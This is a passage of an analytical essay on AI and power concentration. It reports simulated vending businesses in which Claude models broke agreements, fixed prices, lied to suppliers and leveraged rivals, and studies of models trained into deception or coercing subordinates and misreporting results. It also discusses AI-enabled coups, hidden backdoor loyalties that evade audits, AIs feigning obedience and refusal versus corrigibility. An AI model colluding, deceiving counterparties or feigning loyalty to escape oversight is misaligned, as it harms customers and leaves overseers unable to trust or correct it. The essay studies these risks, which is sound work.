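Opus 5 came second in the Arena, although several news reports, including *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), claimed that it had won with $11,182. That figure is its average in the single-agent test, where it had no competitors to betray. Opus 5 may also have broken eleven agreements because it made far more of them than the others did, not because it was less likely to keep each one.

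Opus 5 also acted as a wholesaler to its rivals and offered them discounts that depended on the prices they charged their own customers. Suppose it sold bottles at $1.30 when other suppliers charged $1.50. A rival that needed 1,000 bottles would lose $200 by refusing the deal, so it would accept conditions that cost it up to $200. A wholesaler can use this kind of leverage at little cost and without threats, but the rival can escape it by paying the ordinary price.

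A few days before reports of the contest appeared, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, according to TechFeed. Both findings could be correct, because Anthropic's general tests mostly involve an AI working for a user, while in the Arena it competes against other agents.

### Why the Arena rewards betrayal

The Arena's instructions may explain some of this behaviour. Suppose three machines sell 300 bottles a day between them, and customers always choose the cheapest. If everyone pays $1.50 a bottle and charges $2.15, each agent sells 100 bottles and makes $65 a day. An agent that charges $2.14 instead sells all 300 and makes $192 that day. Suppose its rivals then cut their prices so far that nobody makes any profit from the second day on. After 30 days, the results are:

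| | Profit of the first agent | Profit of each rival | First agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps the agreement | $1,950 | $1,950 | $0 |
| It undercuts on the first day | $192 | $0 | $192 |

An agent should keep the agreement if it wants as much money as possible, but break it if it wants to beat its rivals, even though breaking it leaves the agent with only about a tenth as much money. The goal in the Arena is profit "relative to theirs", which rewards breaking the agreement. That goal also makes it attractive to make a rival dependent and then squeeze it, since a dollar the rival loses improves an agent's position much as a dollar earned does.

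The fixed end date also encourages betrayal. An agent can safely undercut the others on the last day because they have no time to retaliate. If every agent expects this, each has a reason to undercut the day before as well, and so on back towards the start. Real firms usually don't know when their last day will be.

The threat of shutdown gives agents even more reason to win. An agent might cheat because it cares about surviving, wants to follow its instructions, or is playing the ruthless competitor that the instructions seem to describe. We can't tell from the Arena results which explanation is right. Andon could learn more by running the same contest without the threat, or by asking each agent to maximise its own profit and ignore everybody else's.

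So these are not quite ordinary commercial instructions. Most owners want their managers to make money, and few would want to give up profit just to stay ahead of the shop next door. But Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers in the single-agent test, where it had no rivals to beat. GPT-5.5 competed in the Arena and turned down every offer to collude, so the contest does not force a model to collude.

The results offer modest support for instrumental convergence. The models had an open-ended goal, a year to pursue it and plenty of opportunities, and some of them sought control over others because it seemed useful for making money. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they sought control for its own sake. Of Thorstad's three claims, the results support the claim that many agents would pursue power, at least when it is easy to get, but give little support to the claim that they would pursue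 it as far as disempowering humanity.

### Doubts about the results

The samples are small. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least as large as 9 of 12 against 4 of 12 would still turn up about 10% of the time. Andon Labs also notes that Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Email volume doesn't explain the whole gap, because the share of Fable 5's emails about coordination was also more than twice as high. The difference is probably real, but a few dozen more runs would give a clearer answer.

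The models often knew that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". How someone plays a game does not show how they would act in real life, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) similarly notes that the simulation does not prove Opus 5 would behave this way in a live business. The older Claude models that ran Anthropic's real shop had the opposite fault and gave too much away.

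However, a model can also behave better because it knows it is being tested. Opus 4.8 sometimes considered what punishments Andon might have programmed into the simulation, and declined to collude. A model that suspected a test of its ethics could also decline. It is therefore hard to know whether these results overstate or understate how badly the models would behave with a real business. The answer also depends on whether a model can tell a real business from a simulated one, and the two may look much alike when an AI runs the business entirely by email.

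Both tests score only profit. A real firm that refused refunds or lied to its suppliers would lose customers, get sued and find it harder to borrow. If a simulation leaves out most of these consequences, a model that does whatever scores best will look worse than it would in a market where such conduct reduced its profit.

Some people would add that human firms do all of this too. In 1996, the American food company Archer Daniels Midland agreed to pay a $100 million fine for helping to fix the prices of citric acid and lysine, an additive in animal feed. It seems odd to hold a vending-machine AI to a higher standard than a large corporation. An owner might also reasonably want an AI that can tell her about every option, including the ruthless ones.

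But an important check on human firms is that their staff can refuse orders, talk to the police or go to prison. The FBI caught the lysine cartel because an executive at one of the companies secretly recorded its meetings. If AI agents ran all the firms in a cartel, there might be no such executive, and many of the agents might be copies of the same model with the same willingness to collude. For now, models often write down what they are planning, which gives people an advantage over AI cartels that they lack with human ones. Andon found most of its evidence by reading the models' notes.

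It is unclear whether later models have improved. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no section on either vending test. It reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When an operator tells it to make a claim it knows to be false, it more often complies if it thinks the claim will do little harm, so an AI salesperson that behaved this way could tell many small lies.

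### Collusion without messages

Other researchers have tested some of the same behaviour in simpler settings, where its causes are easier to see. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two AI agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The agents used GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. They could see past prices, sales and profits and leave notes for themselves, but could not communicate with each other. The economists instructed them to seek high long-run profits and did not mention collusion.

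In this market, a product costs 1 to make. If each firm chose its best price for the current round alone, both would charge about 1.47. If they acted as one monopoly, they would charge about 1.92, and each would make roughly 50% more profit. The agents consistently ended up charging more than the competitive price of about 1.47, at their customers' expense.

Small differences in the wording of the instructions affected prices. When one version reminded the agents that a lower price usually sells more, they set lower prices, though still above the competitive level. The researchers also examined the agents' written plans and found that prices stayed high partly because each agent expected that undercutting the other would start a price war.

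This is a more worrying form of collusion than Sol's proposal, because there are no incriminating emails. American law against price-fixing generally requires some kind of agreement, and two agents that have learned not to undercut each other may not have made one. Owners who gave the agents innocent instructions might not know about the collusion. But the experiment had two sellers and stable demand. Collusion is usually harder with many sellers, since each gains more customers by undercutting and the others can less easily tell who did it.

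### Training models to win customers

Andon Labs blames Fable 5's conduct on its training, arguing that models learn to misbehave if training rewards it and then rationalize it. An outside company can't check this directly because it doesn't know how Anthropic trained the model. Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University tested the general idea on smaller models in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025).

El and Zou had AI models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Other AI models, simulating customers, voters and readers, chose between competing messages. El and Zou then trained the writing models on the winning messages and measured how honest their new messages were.

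The training worked, but it also made the models less honest. In the paper's main results, a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. In the elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The models became less honest even though they were instructed to stick to the facts.

El and Zou rewarded success with an audience rather than lying itself, but false claims apparently helped. A company that trained its sales agents on completed sales could make them dishonest in the same way without intending to. However, simulated customers may be easier to fool than real ones, and they never come back to complain that a product didn't work. Training on repeat purchases or refunds would reward honesty more.

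### Unequal agents

An AI can also out-negotiate a weaker one without lying or fixing prices. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had AI models negotiate as buyers and sellers of consumer products. Some models got their users significantly better deals than others, and some made expensive mistakes, such as exceeding the buyer's budget or accepting unreasonable terms. If people come to rely on AI agents to shop, those with cheap agents could lose a little on every purchase to those with better ones.

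Bargaining skill is different from leverage, though. A buyer with a weak agent can still walk away from a bad deal if the agent notices that it is bad, but a subordinate has fewer ways out. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (Brazilek, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI managers try to coerce an AI subordinate that refuses a task, and whether they lie about the result afterwards.

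Unlike the other developers' models, Anthropic's models neither resorted to threats nor pretended that the task had succeeded. The results were nearly the reverse in the Arena that spring, when Claude models threatened competitors and fixed prices while GPT-5.5 refused to collude. The two tests differ in many ways, and the original study did not include Fable 5, Sol or Opus 5, which the same group tested later. But a model that treats a subordinate decently may still try to dominate a competitor, so a company that wants to know how an AI will use economic power has to test it in the role it will have.

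## When the AI obeys its owners

An AI that does whatever its owner tells it can be dangerous without any ambition of its own. It will earn a steady profit for an owner who wants one, or help an owner who wants to rule a country. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this kind of harm can start with a system that does exactly what its makers designed it to do.

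If the AI obeys its owners, what matters is whether their goals are benign, indifferent or malign, and it is easier to show that a person has a motive to take control than that an AI does. Thorstad is right that few people want to rule the world, but a few are enough, and many leaders have taken more power than the law gave them. Good intentions don't rule out a takeover either, since Tegmark's fictional Omega Team took over the planet to stop worse people from controlling it.

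An AI may obey someone other than its legal owner. A large AI company has thousands of shareholders, most of whom could not give its models an order. The models might instead obey the chief executive, an engineer with access to the training process, a government that had taken over the company, or a thief with a copy of the model.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Nobody has ever ruled a country alone, because a ruler needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to collect taxes, and engineers to keep the electricity running. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite special-forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

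*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, who decide independently and each have a 99% chance of going along with it. The chance that none of them refuses is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If AI does most of the work and the plotters need only 20 people, the chance rises to about 82%. Real soldiers don't decide independently, because they watch what the others do, and a coup can survive some refusals, but plotters who need fewer people still have fewer possible refusals to worry about.

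Someone who already leads a state or an army has the simplest route to control. He replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer to him personally, perhaps for the sound reason that they cost less, and later orders them to ignore a court or an election. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes the same danger and adds that a company with the most advanced technology might quickly build an automated army from scratch.

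Davidson and his co-authors also worry about secret loyalties. An insider at an AI company could train a model to behave normally until it had a chance to help him. If that model then helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and a government might eventually deploy one of them in its army without knowing whom it served.

In the third route, the leaders of an AI company could keep their best model for themselves and set millions of copies to work on strategy, hacking and weapons design, while everyone else had something weaker. They would need neither an army nor a secret loyalty at the start. In Peru, Montesinos was brought down by one small cable station he had not bribed, which he might have found in time with enough capable AI.

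The mechanism is plausible, but software can't arrest anyone, so until robots can patrol streets and run power stations, a usurper still needs many people, who can strike or desert. Armies also tend to take decades to replace their equipment. The argument is therefore strongest for a future where machines also do most physical work. Before then, it depends on AI being able to persuade enough people to cooperate.

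It also assumes that the AI really is obedient. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one reader argued that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it, because they can't easily have people monitor it at the same time. A coup would therefore make it much easier for an AI with goals of its own to take control. An AI that had only pretended to be loyal could wait until its owner had removed everyone else who might stop it.

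### From a large fortune to the state

Economic dominance is different from seizing the state. A company is economically dominant if it produces a very large share of what people buy and earns a matching share of income. It still pays taxes, and a court can still order it to stop. Someone who has seized the state commands the people or machines that enforce court orders, so no court can stop him. Rockefeller had something like economic dominance in American oil, and the government broke up his company. The Soviet plotters of 1991 tried to seize the state without being rich.

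A dominant AI company could turn its wealth into political power by bribing politicians or by becoming too important to seize. If a handful of firms paid most of the country's taxes, ministers would also be reluctant to offend them. The most direct way would be to sell AI to the state. A firm whose AI ran the army's logistics, the tax office and the police databases would already be doing much of the work of government, and if those systems were secretly loyal to the firm, it could take control of the state without fighting.

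Somebody could still refuse at each step, so the number of people involved matters here too. A minister can cancel a contract as long as officials can do the work themselves or another supplier can take over.

Some people think the first owner of a superintelligence could skip economic dominance. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this the dominance doctrine. Its proponents predict that AI which does its own research will turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one, and that new weapons will then let the leader disarm everyone else with little loss to itself. On this view, money matters mainly at the start, to pay for computers. Proponents assume that the superintelligence will stay under its owner's control, which supporters of a rival "extinction doctrine" deny. Amadori and colleagues also note that a state which won such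 a race might not remain stable at home.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A company could also become dominant just by growing faster than everyone else for long enough. Suppose an actor has 1% of the world's income and its income doubles every year, while everybody else's grows by 3%. Each year, the ratio of its income to theirs rises by a factor of 2/1.03, or about 1.94. The ratio starts at 1 to 99 and has to reach 1 to 1, so the number of years needed is

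ln 99 / ln(2/1.03) ≈ 6.9

After seven years, the actor would have half of the world's income. Three years earlier, it would have had only about 13%, so governments that waited for it to look dominant would have little time left to respond.

No AI company is close to 1% yet. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Reuters, citing a single source, reported in August that Anthropic's revenue had passed an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July. Both figures are unconfirmed. If they are right, the two companies together take in about $135 billion a year, which is roughly the national income of Bulgaria, less than half a per cent of American national income, and about 0.12% of the world's $110 trillion.

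Even this comparison overstates their size, because much of their revenue goes straight to the firms that supply chips, electricity and data centres, while national income counts only the value each firm adds.

Their growth is more striking than their size. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualized revenue was over $20 billion in 2025, so the reported $70 billion would mean it had more than tripled in less than a year. The table shows how long an actor would take to reach half of the world's income if it started with 1%, or with 0.064%, the share that $70 billion represents. Everyone else's income again grows by 3% a year. The second column assumes that the actor reinvests everything at a return of 100%, which would double its income each year if it paid no tax.

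| Yearly growth | Tax rate that slows it to this | Years to half, from 1% | Years to half, from 0.064% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 7 | 11 |
| 50% | 50% | 12 | 20 |
| 20% | 80% | 30 | 48 |
| 10% | 90% | 70 | 112 |

The starting point matters much less than the growth rate. A company with a sixteenth of the income needs only about four more years if its income keeps doubling every year, but a fall in growth from 100% to 10% delays the date by generations. A 50% tax delays it by five to nine years, and the tax would have to reach 97% to stop the company's share from rising. A government would also have to collect the tax from a company that could move its profits abroad or bargain with ministers who needed its services.

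Physical limits are a better reason to doubt the seven-year figure. An actor that started with $1.1 trillion of the world's $110 trillion annual income would have to earn about $141 trillion in the seventh year, and total output would be two and a half times today's. If production took as much energy per dollar as it does now, the world would also need two and a half times as much energy within seven years. Software companies can triple their sales in a year because they start small and rent computers that already exist, but the last few doublings would require building mines, factories and power stations faster than anyone ever has.

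Limited demand would also hold down an actor's income. If it made a hundred times as much of something, it would have to cut the price to sell it all, so its income would grow more slowly than its output. Competitors would copy what they could, and Nordhaus found that inventors have usually kept only a small part of the value of their inventions.

But a person or company doesn't need half of the world's income to cause trouble. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, notes that Rockefeller's wealth was about 2% of American GDP in his day. The same share would now be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk, with roughly $700 billion, had already passed that before AI had most of its economic effect. Amodei can imagine AI companies and their suppliers taking in about $3 trillion a year, with personal fortunes well into the trillions.

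The 2% figure overstates Rockefeller's dominance because it compares a lifetime's fortune with a single year's GDP. American households own between five and six times the country's GDP, so a fortune of $600 billion is less than half a per cent of their wealth. Amodei's other worry, which applies the argument about coups to voters instead of soldiers, seems more serious. He thinks democracy rests partly on the economy needing most of the population, and that this bargain could fail if the economy no longer needed them.

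### Whether one company would win

The arithmetic holds only if one actor stays ahead of its competitors, and economists and lawyers disagree about whether an AI company could. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Railways are the usual example, because laying a second track beside the first is very expensive and each extra passenger costs almost nothing. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the market for the most capable AI models tends towards natural monopoly, because training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap. The company behind a popular model may also collect data from its users, which helps it improve the model and attract more users.

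Goldstein and Salib (2026), the lawyer and philosopher who want to give AIs contract rights, reject this argument in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* because it overlooks how little it costs to follow the leader. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a much better model for just over $5 million, although that figure excludes the cost of the research behind it. The cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months. Getting ahead is also disproportionately expensive, because doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing. As a result, companies that give their models away have tended to match the leaders within about six months.

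They think training costs are modest relative to the market. A model that cost $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run could bring in more than $10 billion, which leaves room for several firms. They also doubt that user data gives leaders a lasting advantage. Models now improve mainly by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check, so a company needs engineers who can design good problems more than it needs many users. Customers also have different tastes, and some will pay for one company's model for writing and another's for code.

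Goldstein and Salib illustrate how this could affect wealth with a scenario in which world output grows by 10% a year and reaches $672 trillion in 2045. Four AI companies have automated about 6% of the economy, and each has $10 trillion in annual revenue. Competition holds their profit margins to 1%, about what American grocery shops earn, so each makes $100 billion in profit, a smaller share of world output than Google earns today.

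They present this as one possibility among many, and it depends almost entirely on the profit margin. At 30%, each company would make $3 trillion a year. Even at 1%, they describe the companies as "immensely powerful". By Emerson's rule, that power would come from their customers' dependence, which profit doesn't measure. With four similar suppliers, though, customers could at least switch to another.

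The dispute is partly about which market to look at. Goldstein and Salib discuss only general-purpose models and accept that the markets for chips and cloud computing look more concentrated. Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers the whole supply chain and finds that parts of it are monopolies or close to it. A firm that controls one layer can use it to gain power in the next. The LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a company that rents out computing power and favours its own models over its competitors'. So even with a dozen good models available, one or two companies could decide who gets the chips to run them.

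Competition also works only on products that a company sells. Rivals can't undercut the price of a model that its owner uses in secret, and may find it harder to copy. Davidson and his co-authors fear this situation, and DeepSeek provides little evidence about it.

A rival six months behind may not be close enough, either. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which growth itself speeds up, so that an economy's size at time t is

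E(t) = e^(tⁿ), with n greater than 1

Suppose one group is ahead of another on this curve by a time c. When n is 2, the leader is larger by a factor of e^(2ct + c²). If c is 1, the leader is about 20 times as large at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2, although both follow the same curve. With t in years and a lead of only six months, the leader is about 3.5 times as large after one year and 9.5 times as large after two. If both economies instead doubled every year, a group six months ahead would always be about 1.4 times as large.

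Fast followers therefore protect the balance of power if growth is steady, but much less if it accelerates. Nobody knows which to expect once AI does most AI research. Growth can't keep accelerating for long in a world with limited land and energy, but a few years of acceleration might be enough for a leader to upset the balance.

### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey to cover the risk of power centralisation. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over the next five years. After each round, they could read the others' anonymous reasons and change their answers. Power centralisation was among the five risks with the highest expected severity. It was also one of five that the panel thought more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe even if companies and governments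 took practical steps to reduce them. Another of those five was inequality and unemployment.

A catastrophe in this survey could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. These outcomes differ greatly in severity. A hundred billion dollars is less than the reported combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and an expert who had that threshold in mind was predicting something far milder than a permanent dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies. The ranking is more informative than the 10% figure. It shows that people who know the field worry about concentrated power as much as almost anything else AI might do, but the survey doesn't show how likely they think it is that one person or company will take over.

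### An AI that refuses

An AI that obeys every order will serve a tyrant, so one remedy is to build AIs that refuse to help with a seizure of power, as some of the soldiers did in Moscow. This conflicts with corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, because an AI that refuses is acting on its own values. If those values are wrong and the AI also resists correction, people may be unable to fix them.

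Mistakes would be common even if the AI were a good judge. Suppose it gets a million politically sensitive requests, of which 100 are part of a real attempt to seize power. It recognises 99% of these and wrongly suspects 1% of the others. It will then suspect about 10,100 requests and be right about 99 of them, or about one in a hundred. If it only declines to help, it will annoy some honest officials and campaign managers. If it freezes accounts or locks people out of computers, it will do so to about a hundred innocent people for every guilty one, and will hold a good deal of power itself.

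Anthropic tries to get the benefit of refusal without this danger in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. This long document describes how Claude should think and behave, and the company also uses it in training. In it, Anthropic repeats the historical argument about coups and asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" they have always needed. Claude must never help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the economy or military force. In less extreme cases, Claude has to judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether someone is getting it through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it, and whether it depends on secrecy.

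Under the constitution, Claude can say that it disagrees and decline to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist when Anthropic retrains it or switches it off. If it has strong evidence that somebody has stolen it, or that Anthropic's leadership is engaged in extreme misconduct, it should withdraw its help and become passive, but still not fight back. The constitution also bans Claude from helping with a seizure of power, but does not require it to prevent seizures by others.

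This is a sensible compromise while nobody can verify an AI's values, but it protects people much less from Anthropic than from Anthropic's customers, because Anthropic controls the training. If its leaders wanted a model that would help them take power, they could train the refusal out, and a Claude that followed the constitution would object but let them do it. The constitution also covers only the company's general models, and Anthropic says it has some specialised models that don't fully fit it.

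Customers can also get around a refusal by using another company's model, or by splitting a plan into tasks that each look harmless, so that no copy of Claude sees enough of it to object. A thousand copies of one model are less likely than a thousand soldiers to include one that works out what is going on, because the copies will tend to miss the same clues.

The constitution restricts the pursuit of wealth much less. It tells Claude not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways, and to be willing to refuse power it shouldn't have. Claude should not, for example, open a secret trading account to pay for its own plans. But an owner who tells Claude to make as much money as possible has authorised it to do so, and the constitution says that people seek advantage legitimately all the time in business and politics. If a company came to earn half of the world's income by selling good products,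 it might never have given Claude an order that Claude should refuse.

A model may also break its written rules. Fable 5 came out five months after the constitution, yet in Andon Labs' simulated vending machine businesses it formed price-fixing cartels and planned to make a competitor dependent on it. This shows that a Claude model can recognise conduct as wrong and continue, but it doesn't show that the model would help with a coup, which is far more serious than price-fixing.

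### Checks from outside

If the people who train an AI can remove its ethical constraints, someone else has to oversee those people. Davidson and colleagues recommend independent audits to check AI models for secret loyalties. They also want rules against helping with coups to cover the models a company uses internally as well as those it sells. Finally, they recommend that companies share their most powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has sole access.

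An auditor who only talks to a model is unlikely to find a well-hidden loyalty. Suppose the loyalty appears only when somebody types a password of 12 random letters and digits. There are about 3 × 10²¹ such passwords, and trying a billion every second would take around 100,000 years. An auditor would do better to examine the training data, the model's internal workings and the records of who changed what, so the company has to show outsiders its most valuable secrets. The audit also doesn't cover any version the company trains the following week.

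Sharing access is harder to evade, since a usurper whose opponents have equally good AI has no special advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the essential parts of chip production across several democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. But wider access also makes an AI that can design weapons available to more people who might use them. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that agreements to share power are feasible only if people make them early. A company has a reason to accept limits on the winner while it doesn't know whether it will win, but loses that reason once it is clearly ahead.

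On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but as NDTV Profit reported, nobody can enforce it in court.

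The accord could still do some good. An auditor who resigned in protest would alert journalists, investors and Congress, and a company that had publicly promised an audit would be embarrassed to cancel it. But a company about to gain decisive power would have little reason to care about embarrassment. Trump also said he would choose the person who oversees the accord. That appointee might restrain a chief executive, but would be badly placed to stop a president who wanted to use the companies' AI to stay in office.

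## Loss of control through ordinary competition

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no one tried to take it from them and every AI did what its owner asked. Firms and governments would replace people with AI because it was cheaper or better, and would then have less reason to serve people. An auditor looking for secret loyalties in the AIs would find nothing wrong.

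At present, the economy serves people partly because it depends on their work. A café sells coffee to people who have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials. People also have influence through voting and shopping, but Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed may matter more, and that this influence is easy to overlook because people have always been needed.

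### How firms, governments and culture come to need people less

Suppose a firm pays an accountant $60,000 a year, and an AI could do the same work for $6,000. A kind owner might keep the accountant, but a rival that switches to AI can charge less and take the firm's customers. The law also makes people more expensive, since employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules that don't apply to software. Students who expect AI to take over accountancy may stop training for it, leaving firms with fewer people to hire. Eventually managers lose their jobs too, because a firm that waits for a human to approve each purchase is slower than one that doesn't.

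People might get little warning from wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first because cheap machines make the people who do the remaining tasks more productive. Wages then collapse before machines can do every task.

Governments have similar reasons to replace people with AI. AI officials would work all night, take no bribes and never join a rival faction, and a country whose army kept human decision-makers might lose a war to one whose army used AI instead. But rulers gave people schools and political rights partly because they needed educated workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. A government that got its money from AI companies and its policing from machines would depend on those companies and lose little by neglecting the public.

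Culture is the most speculative part of the argument. Songs, customs and beliefs have always needed people to pass them on, so a belief that killed everyone who held it disappeared. If AIs also wrote, recommended and absorbed most of what circulated, a belief that harmed people could last much longer. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes showed a moody, hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. A few lines of instructions can now make other companies' models behave like Sydney.

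Each of these changes can speed up the others. Firms that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. A government that relies on these firms' taxes has a reason to give them looser rules and cheap electricity, which speeds up automation. People who get their news, advice and companionship from AI may be less inclined to resist these changes and may find it harder to organise against them.

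### A tax example

Suppose a country's income is 100, of which workers earn 60 in wages and owners of capital get the rest. AI then raises total income to 400, but wages fall to 40. The government taxes all income at 25%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 400 |
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 360 |
| Tax revenue | 25 | 100 |
| Tax that workers pay | 15 | 10 |
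| Workers' share of revenue | 60% | 10% |

The government's revenue has quadrupled, but workers now provide only a tenth of it. A general strike would once have cost the government at least 60% of its revenue, and probably more, because the factories would have stopped too. Now it would lose only the workers' tenth, because the machines would keep running.

Workers need not become poorer. Their wages after tax fall from 45 to 30, but the government could keep spending 25 and share the other 75 among them. They would then have 105, more than twice their original 45, but about 71% of it would come from the government. By Emerson's rule, the government would have gained power over them, because they would depend on it far more than it depended on them.

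The example leaves out votes. Pensioners pay relatively little tax in many democracies and still get generous treatment, because they vote in large numbers. People without jobs could do the same. But a vote is useful only if officials count it and soldiers accept the result, and AI might replace many of these people as well.

### The comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens' work. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay little tax may have less reason to demand a say in government. Such a state can be generous. Kuwait charges its citizens no income tax, gives them free healthcare and employs most of those who work. But in May 2024 its emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution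 for up to four years.

Oil does not always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one while saving more than $1.5 trillion. Political scientists disagree about the general pattern. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over many decades, found in 2011 that reliance on oil did not make them more authoritarian. Many countries developing advanced AI have long had elections and independent courts, so they may be more like Norway than Kuwait.

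But Norway offers only limited reassurance. Its government has always needed its people, who still pay high taxes on their wages and do most of the country's work.

Another weakness in the comparison is that even an oil state needs people to produce the oil and defend the government. In late 1978, striking workers halted Iran's oil exports. The shah left in January, and in February the army declared itself neutral, which ended the monarchy. An AI-run economy might be able to do the work of both the oil workers and the soldiers, so people there could have less leverage than the citizens of any oil state have had.

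Oil states also trade with countries full of productive people, and some of their citizens can move there. If AI replaced workers everywhere, no such countries would be left.

### The ascended economy and the production web

The idea that an economy could stop serving people is older than *Gradual Disempowerment*. In a 2016 Slate Star Codex post, *Ascended Economy?*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers drive their children to football. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots because each replacement is more profitable. Then an automated fund buys the company, and its batteries go into trucks that carry materials between other automated companies. The economy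 would still be growing, but it would no longer benefit anyone.

Alexander doubted that this would happen easily. The first companies have to sell to people, and later ones have to sell to those companies, so all of them should ultimately depend on human demand. People should also be the final owners, even if they own companies through many layers of funds. A closed loop could still form by accident. One company might trade mining robots for another's steel, and the two could grow forever without making anything a person wanted. Small errors could also build up over a long chain of companies. If each company served 99% of the purpose of the one before it, the hundredth would serve only about 37% of the original.

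The AI researcher Andrew Critch told a darker version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies that adopt software that can do a manager's job pull ahead of those that don't. Automated firms in mining, construction and electricity begin to trade mainly with one another, forming what he calls a "production web". They sell people excellent goods very cheaply, so it is hard to prove in court that they have harmed consumers. Countries with strict rules loosen them or decline. By the time people realise that the web is no longer serving them, they can't shut it down without a civil war. It eventually uses up the farmland and water they need to survive.

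Critch retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating instead of being bypassed. Both versions ended the same way, because competition kept pushing towards faster production no matter who took each step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which will still get there if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. If he is right, fixing or closing a single company would change little, because a competitor would take its place.

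The story does not explain very well why the companies' owners put up with it. An AI loyal to its shareholders would send them the profits, which they could spend on food and clean water.

### Whether owning shares would keep people in control

On the optimistic view, people could live off income from the machines they own, as landlords live off rent, even if their work were worth nothing. They could replace a company's directors as shareholders and tax and regulate the company as voters.

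Against this, Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy. At the start of the Industrial Revolution it owned most of the country's land and dominated Parliament, but industrialists who had started with far less overtook it because land was no longer the best thing to own. People who own houses or shares in today's companies could fall behind in a similar way if most of the growth came from AI firms that did not exist yet.

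Human owners may be unable to protect their share of total wealth by buying a small stake in everything, because many new firms are not for sale to the public. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, reports that privately held firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% to 19% since 2000. If missing out on some of the new wealth each year reduced human owners' share of the total by 1% a year, that share would halve in 69 years. At 10% a year, it would halve in less than seven.

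The aristocrats, however, lost ground to other people, since steam engines couldn't own anything. For now AIs can't either, so wealth that today's owners lose would mostly go to the founders of new companies. It would go to AIs only if the law let them own property, or if they controlled companies that no human really owned. Some aristocrats also stayed rich despite their relative decline. The Grosvenors, who are among the richest families in Britain, still own land in central London that came to them through a marriage in 1677.

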